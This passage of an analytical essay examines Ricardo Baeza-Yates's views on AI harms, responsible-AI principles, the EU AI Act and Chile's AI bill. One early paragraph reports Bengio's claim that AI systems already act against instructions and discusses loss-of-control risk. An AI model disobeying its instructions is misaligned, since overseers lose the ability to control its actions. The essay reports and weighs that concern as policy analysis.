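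He was harder on the other camp in his 2023 essay. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which had over 26,000 signatures by mid-April. Baeza-Yates wrote that the letter relied on exaggerated future dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. He gave no argument of his own for calling these dangers exaggerated. He credited the letter with attracting public attention but said it had several underlying ethical problems, citing a reply by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who had written a well-known critique of language models.

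Researchers who fear losing control of AI have a good reply, because their argument requires only a system that skilfully pursues a goal over many steps and can't be relied on to follow instructions. It doesn't require AGI or understanding. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence of skill. Sur's Spanish-language essay *La inteligencia que inquieta* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the 2023 letter, said in a May 2026 interview that there is already empirical evidence of AI systems acting against instructions. Baeza-Yates's own examples also support the argument. If developers can't stop a chatbot from inventing a biography, they have little reason to be confident that a more capable system will do as they say.

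He even agrees with people who wanted the pause that technology companies are caught in a race. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that these companies used to have to run twice as fast to stay in the same place, like Alice in Lewis Carroll's story, and now have to run ten times as fast because a rival is trying to get ahead. He said that ethics lags behind until something bad happens.

An AI system that disobeys an instruction is still a long way from one that people can't stop, and Bengio's evidence doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Other experts share Baeza-Yates's priorities. Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, said in September 2026 that AI is not going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions (del Castillo, 2026, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*). But loss of control was easier to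 dismiss as a future problem in 2023. Anyone who calls it exaggerated now has to explain why the disobedience already observed will stay small or correctable.

Baeza-Yates welcomed Gates's essay as a counterweight to dystopian predictions, but it also contains one. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) mostly asks how to stop AI from widening the gap between rich and poor and how to protect people who lose their livelihoods. But he also warns of new cyber and biological risks and of systems that people may struggle to control, as Axios notes in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). The *El Mercurio* article gives Baeza-Yates's views on jobs, inequality and international cooperation, but not on whether people can control AI systems.

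### The harms he puts first

The order of his worries varies slightly between interviews. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that his first concern was laziness, because people stop learning what an app can do for them. He then said that mental health and disinformation were perhaps the two most important harms, leaving discrimination aside. Jobs and inequality became more prominent in 2026, when he was responding to Gates.

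His 2023 essay described disinformation as the possible end of digital truth. He pointed to fake pictures of the pope in fashionable clothes and of Donald Trump under arrest, and to software that could make anyone appear to say anything on video. He expected that most "truths and falsehoods" on the web would no longer come from people, and that AI would increasingly learn from its own output. He later called 2024 the year of disinformation, with elections in more than a hundred countries, and said that disinformation has a much greater effect than people think. He gave no measurement of that effect, but quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that the easiest people to manipulate are those who think nobody can manipulate them. That may be true, but it allows anyone who doubts the effect to be counted as evidence for it. To show an effect on elections, researchers would have to compare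 voters who saw the false material with similar voters who didn't.

As one remedy, he imagines an app that acts as a "digital conscience" and notifies users when someone has lied to them or tried to manipulate them, and when they have done the same to others. The app would have to distinguish true statements from false ones, which he said ChatGPT could not do. He seems to see the difficulty, since he adds that the app would report what it "believes" to be false.

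His main example on mental health is a man who died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot that had a female persona called Eliza, a case the Belgian press reported in March 2023. Baeza-Yates thinks the last conversation clearly helped the man to decide. The case shows why his warning about human language matters, because a person can become attached to a system whether or not it understands anything. But one case can't show how common such cases are, or what would have happened without the chatbot.

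His example of a lost skill is finding one's way through a city without GPS. He worries that reading and writing could go the same way, and he advises doctoral students not to generate text with chatbots because laziness leads to mediocrity, even though chatbots are faster and "casi tan buenos como uno mismo" (almost as good as oneself). That is a much higher opinion of chatbots than in 2023, when he described them as bluffing machines. Losing a skill matters more when people need it to supervise the machine than when few people need it at all, as with navigating by the stars. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation makes skilled human judgement more necessary while weakening it through disuse. A student who never learns to write a good argument will also find it harder to notice flaws in a chatbot's.

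He makes a similar argument about work. He told *El Mercurio* that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and created others, but that most of the jobs now disappearing are the easiest to get and the first ones people take after university. He argues that it will be hard to be an apprentice, and that nobody becomes a master without first being an apprentice. His paradox of the AI surgeon, which needs excellent human surgeons to learn from, raises the same problem. He isn't against automation itself. In his utopia, AI does all the jobs people dislike, everyone receives a universal wage, and there are far more writers, musicians and dancers.

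As evidence, he said that youth unemployment in the United States has risen. Official figures support this up to a year before he spoke. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 at 9.8% in July 2024 and 10.8% in July 2025. These figures don't show that AI was the cause, because people looking for a first job suffer early when employers hire less for any reason. A better test would compare young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work with young workers elsewhere.

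He also said that AI has increased the digital divide because half the planet can't use generative AI, for reasons that include having no internet and not speaking a widely used language. Half looks too high. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, a little over a quarter of the world's population. To reach half, language and other obstacles would have to exclude almost 2 billion people who are online. Some of them speak languages that chatbots handle badly, but many also speak a national language that chatbots handle adequately. Half is more plausible as an estimate of those who can't use generative AI well.

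The size of the gap doesn't show that AI has widened it, but his reasoning is plausible, because a powerful new tool that only connected people can use puts everyone else at a greater disadvantage. He also makes the broader claim that AI is making a few people rich while those who suffer from it are generally the poorest, but he gives no figures. He thinks it will be hard to change course without coordinated global action, and agrees with Gates that none exists.

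## Responsible AI and his case against the European model of regulation

In *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, Baeza-Yates explains why he avoids the more common terms "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" (*IA confiable*). He argues that AI cannot be ethical because ethics is human, not a feature of a technology. He calls "trustworthy AI" slanted because everyone knows these systems don't work reliably all the time. He also argues that the term puts the burden on users to decide whether to trust a system, rather than on the people who made it.

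His argument against "ethical AI" would also rule out "responsible AI", because responsibility is as human as ethics and a program can't answer for anything. If "responsible AI" is shorthand for people building AI responsibly, "ethical AI" can be read the same way. His list of desirable properties even includes one that he translates as "trustworthy", under the heading of responsibility. He has a good practical reason for preferring "responsible", since it makes people ask who is responsible. But the label doesn't determine who bears the burden. The first article of the EU AI Act promotes "trustworthy" AI, yet most of the duties in the Act fall on the companies that supply the systems.

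### The ACM principles and the target-group test

In October 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body with over 100,000 members, published nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. Baeza-Yates co-wrote the principles, which are also available in Spanish. They cover legitimacy and competence; minimising harm; security and privacy; transparency; interpretability and explainability; maintainability; contestability and auditability; accountability and responsibility; and limiting environmental impact.

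Baeza-Yates says he pushed for the first principle, legitimacy and competence. Before designers build a system, they should have the authority to do so, know the field where people will use it, and have a scientific basis for what it is supposed to do. They should also check that its risks are in proportion to the problem. A system can satisfy the technical principles and still fail this one. For example, software designed to judge a job applicant's honesty from their face could be secure, well documented and equally accurate for men and women, but there would still be no scientific reason to use it.

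He distinguishes interpretability from explainability, although the ACM puts them in one principle. A model is interpretable if a person can understand how it makes decisions, and explainable if a person can understand why it made a particular decision, including which facts counted and by how much. For example, a bank's model that adds points for income and subtracts points for debt is interpretable because anyone can follow the method. If the bank tells a customer that she lost 30 points for her debts and missed the threshold by 10, it has also explained its decision. The bank can't follow a deep neural network's whole calculation, but it can lower the debt figure, see whether the answer changes and tell her the result. This helps her, though it may leave out other things that influenced the network.

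Once a developer has met every legal requirement, Baeza-Yates's first ethical question is whether they would use their own product if they belonged to its target group. If not, there is an ethical problem. If so, he hopes the reason isn't that they know the product favours people like them.

The test is quick, and it would catch a loan app whose designers would never borrow on its terms. But "target group" is ambiguous. Employers buy software that ranks job applicants, while the applicants are harmed by its mistakes, so the group has to include everyone the system evaluates. The test also depends on the developer's imagination, and a 30-year-old engineer may not foresee what will confuse an 80-year-old. Finally, it misses harms that satisfied users cause collectively. People who enjoy making fake videos would all answer yes, but they could produce the disinformation that worries Baeza-Yates.

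### His case against the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known example of risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses in higher risk classes. Baeza-Yates described the draft in 2023 as having three levels of risk and an implicit fourth level without risk. He listed the same four levels when Martínez and Gutiérrez interviewed him after his 2024 prize. These levels roughly match those in the Act.

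| His label | What the Act does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Bans the practice | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
| High | Allows the use, with duties on data, testing, documentation and human oversight | Ranking job applicants |
| Low | Requires openness towards the people concerned | A chatbot that talks to customers |
| No risk | Adds hardly any duties | A spam filter |

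The European Commission calls the last two "limited" and "minimal" risk. The duties can overlap, because a high-risk system that talks to people must also tell them it is a machine. His later account's main omission is the separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, although he had noted in 2023 that the EU was adding a provision on generative AI.

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

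Baeza-Yates's main objection to the European model is that it regulates a technology, while he thinks governments should regulate problems, whatever technology causes them. In 2023 he asked whether the EU would next have to regulate blockchain and quantum computing, with rules consistent with all the earlier ones. He thinks the law already takes the right approach to food, medicines, transport and privacy.

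The Act is closer to this approach than he suggests, because its high-risk list consists mainly of uses in areas such as education, employment and policing. But that doesn't fully answer him, since he also objects to regulating the *use* of a technology. If two employers wrongly reject the same applicant, one with a machine-learning system and the other with fixed rules that a manager typed into a program, the Act covers the first and generally not the second. The learned system arguably warrants extra testing, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. But the applicant still has less protection against the second employer, and this is his best point. His comparison with medicine helps him less, because regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale and the EU sorts medical devices into risk classes.

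He also argues that risk is a continuous variable, so the four levels don't really exist. He calls them a classic cognitive bias and compares them to racial categories, which he also considers invented. But a legal category doesn't have to exist in nature. Blood alcohol is continuous too, and drivers still need to know the limit. Baeza-Yates accepts such thresholds in his own field. A medical model may give each patient a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. He recommends accepting more false alarms, which a doctor can clear up, to avoid missing people who are ill. Legislators have a similar choice between burdening harmless systems and missing dangerous ones.

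A legal threshold can still be set at the wrong level. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), an analysis for the Universidad Católica de Chile, predicted that most new models would reach that threshold in 2025. If so, the threshold will need frequent updating to single out the most powerful models.

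Baeza-Yates adds that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk or the impact of an AI application. He is right if he means that there is no agreed numerical measure, but people can rank risks without one. An error in software that controls a dam is plainly worse than one in software that recommends songs. His own proposals depend on such judgements. Under the legitimacy principle, designers should weigh risks against the problem, and his 2023 list of requirements begins with an assessment of the impact on human rights. Measurement is a difficulty when a company has to prove that its product complies. Delays to the technical standards were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the postponement.

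His example of harm from software that isn't AI is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the accused had little access to the records that might have provided it. His target-group test might not have helped, because an engineer who believed Horizon's figures would have been happy to run a branch with it.

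Horizon is strong evidence that a law limited to AI leaves serious harms uncovered, but it doesn't justify having no AI law, since a country can have both AI-specific and broader laws. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about people, and the EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software in general.

Finally, Baeza-Yates calls it a fallacy that regulation harms innovation, a view he associates with the United States. He argues that not all innovation is positive, and that good regulation produces the best innovation and prevents the bad kind. This is almost true by definition, since nobody would call a rule good if it blocked useful products and prevented no harm, so it doesn't help anyone tell good rules from bad ones. Amunátegui and colleagues complain more specifically that classifying risks in advance makes companies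 bear the cost of legal uncertainty before they can enter the market. They oppose the European model largely because of what it costs innovators, whereas Baeza-Yates thinks it regulates the wrong thing.

His alternative, sectoral regulation, also has a weakness, because the same chatbot can give medical advice and act as a companion. A health regulator can set rules for the advice, but it has no obvious authority over the training that shapes both uses, and companionship may have no regulator. The chatbot in the Belgian suicide case he wrote about in 2023 is an example. Amunátegui and colleagues say that a framework law for AI makes as little sense as one for electricity. But Chile has a general law on electricity services, which covers generation, transmission and distribution and leaves appliances to other rules. Similarly, one law could cover the companies that train and supply models,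 and sectoral rules could cover the products built on them.

### China, Australia and the 2023 list

Baeza-Yates praises China's 2023 rules on generative AI, although they regulate a technology by name. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that the Chinese had understood that disinformation threatens any form of government. He likes the rules' breadth, which he says covers copyright, training data, manipulation and mental health. He suggests that Chile study them and copy what is useful. He didn't mention that they also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A state that decides what counts as false information can use such rules against its critics.

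He also praises Australia's age limit for social media, which since December 2025 has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with no penalties for children or parents. This law, too, sets a sharp cutoff on a continuous variable, because a child changes little between the day before a sixteenth birthday and the day after.

His 2023 essay gives the most detailed account of what he would require. He proposed ten measures to use until laws could be passed, and wanted them for every application, "independientemente si usa IA o no" (whether or not it uses AI), although some of them don't suit all software.

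| Requirement | Does it suit all software? |
| --- | --- |
| Human rights impact assessment and certified competence of the team | Yes, but it is heavy for minor programs |
| No discrimination in the results | Yes, where the software affects how people are treated |
| Respect for intellectual property in training data | Only if the system learns from data |
| True and accurate results | No, since some programs exist to produce fiction |
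| Watermarks on the results | Only for generated content |
| Analysis of cybersecurity and privacy | Yes |
| Extensive evaluation before public release | Only if the effort depends on the stakes |
| No use of terms of service to avoid liability | Yes |
| A way for users to complain | Yes |
| No anonymous users | Possible, but at a cost to privacy |

He cites China's draft rules of April 2023 for seven of the ten. The Chinese government later softened one of these, replacing the requirement that generated content be true and accurate with a call for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The ban on anonymity conflicts with his concern for privacy, since people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a corrupt employer have good reason to withhold their names.

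Evaluation before release is harder to reconcile with his views on risk. If every application needs an extensive evaluation, even a student's calculator needs one. Exempting the calculator requires sorting applications by how much harm they could do, which is risk-based regulation.

On the most charitable reading, he wants lasting laws to be technology-neutral but accepts specific measures for urgent problems. A watermark rule could then apply to any realistic fake, including one made by hand in photo-editing software, and pre-release tests could apply to any product capable of serious harm. The Australian law fits this reading because it addresses harm to children, and he recommends only the useful parts of China's rules. This reading makes his position coherent but brings it closer to the EU's, because the Act already requires providers to mark synthetic content and to assess high-risk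 systems before selling them. His remaining disagreement would mostly be about scope, because he wants such duties to extend to all software.

### Chile's AI bill

In 2025, Graells-Garrido asked him what he would tell Chile's president. He advised against copying the EU and recommended rules that cover all software and are set by area, such as health or education, regardless of the technology. He would like Chile to be the world's example of responsible AI, starting with the government's own systems. He said Chile had once served as an economic experiment without democratic consent, but could decide democratically this time.

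Regulating by sector isn't quite the same as regulating the problem, because data protection, his own example of a well-chosen problem, cuts across every sector. Chile passed a new data protection law in 2024, but such laws also need institutions and time. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), a Senate committee unanimously backed the general idea of a bill in October 2026 that would delay the law until December 2027, partly so that the new data protection agency could write its rules. A bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, also starts from a single problem. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Deputies approved this bill in general in July with 128 votes, and that it would recognise a right to "digital integrity".

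Chile's main AI bill follows the European model he opposes. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced it in May 2024, and it reached the Senate with 18 permanent articles, down from 32. Its four risk classes are unacceptable, high, limited and without evident risk. It would ban social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 20,000 UTM (a Chilean unit for taxes and fines), or about US$1.4 million. The bill classifies "uses", but its definition of use includes developing and testing a system. Baeza-Yates's complaint that such laws really regulate the technology therefore applies more strongly to the Chilean text than to the European one.

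Baeza-Yates warned Martínez and Gutiérrez that Chile was about to copy many mistaken European ideas. More than 35 people and organisations presented their views to the Chamber's science committee in 2023 and 2024, but his interviews don't show that he was among them.

Amunátegui and colleagues agree with much of Baeza-Yates's advice. They want sectoral rules instead of risk classes, and they note that digital harms aren't unique to AI. Like OptIA, the observatory he co-founded, they want independent scrutiny of the state's algorithms, with an audit before a public body uses an algorithm to allocate benefits. But they also propose minimum technical standards for building any AI model, which would partly fill the gap that sectoral rules leave. These standards would apply to AI, not to all software.

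They differ most from him on what should happen before a product causes harm. He wants extensive evaluation before release. They would leave most private disputes to the courts, where the injured person would normally have to prove fault. A company certified to a recognised standard would be presumed to have taken due care. The burden of proof could shift to the company if it failed to keep proper records or destroyed evidence. That exception matters in cases like Horizon, where the people harmed had to challenge software whose records belonged to the other side. Courts also deal poorly with small losses spread over many people, as the Universidad Católica analysis acknowledges. If a faulty program overcharged 100,000 customers by 5,000 pesos each, the total would be 500 million pesos, but hardly anyone would sue alone over about five dollars.

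President José Antonio Kast's government has since turned against the risk categories. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that in August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruente" (incoherent) and looked to the United States and Singapore for alternatives. By October she was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Her draft met technical, legal and financial objections inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) singles out a tax break that would let technology firms write off the full cost of investments early.

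In November the Senate's science committee stopped waiting for her text and unanimously approved the general idea of the existing bill, clearing it for a vote by the full Senate. The government filed its replacement on 4 December. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, concentrates on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. The lack of prior authorisation is a smaller change than it sounds, because Boric's science ministry had said its bill didn't require any either.

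The replacement matches Baeza-Yates's advice on Europe and partly matches his advice on regulating by sector. But it is still a law about AI, and the minister presents it as a guarantee of the freedom to innovate, whereas Baeza-Yates wants rules that also stop bad innovation. Experts quoted in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) had warned in September that the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Leaving penalties to sectoral laws protects people only where those laws already cover the harm. Elsewhere, Congress would still have to write the sectoral rules Baeza-Yates calls for.
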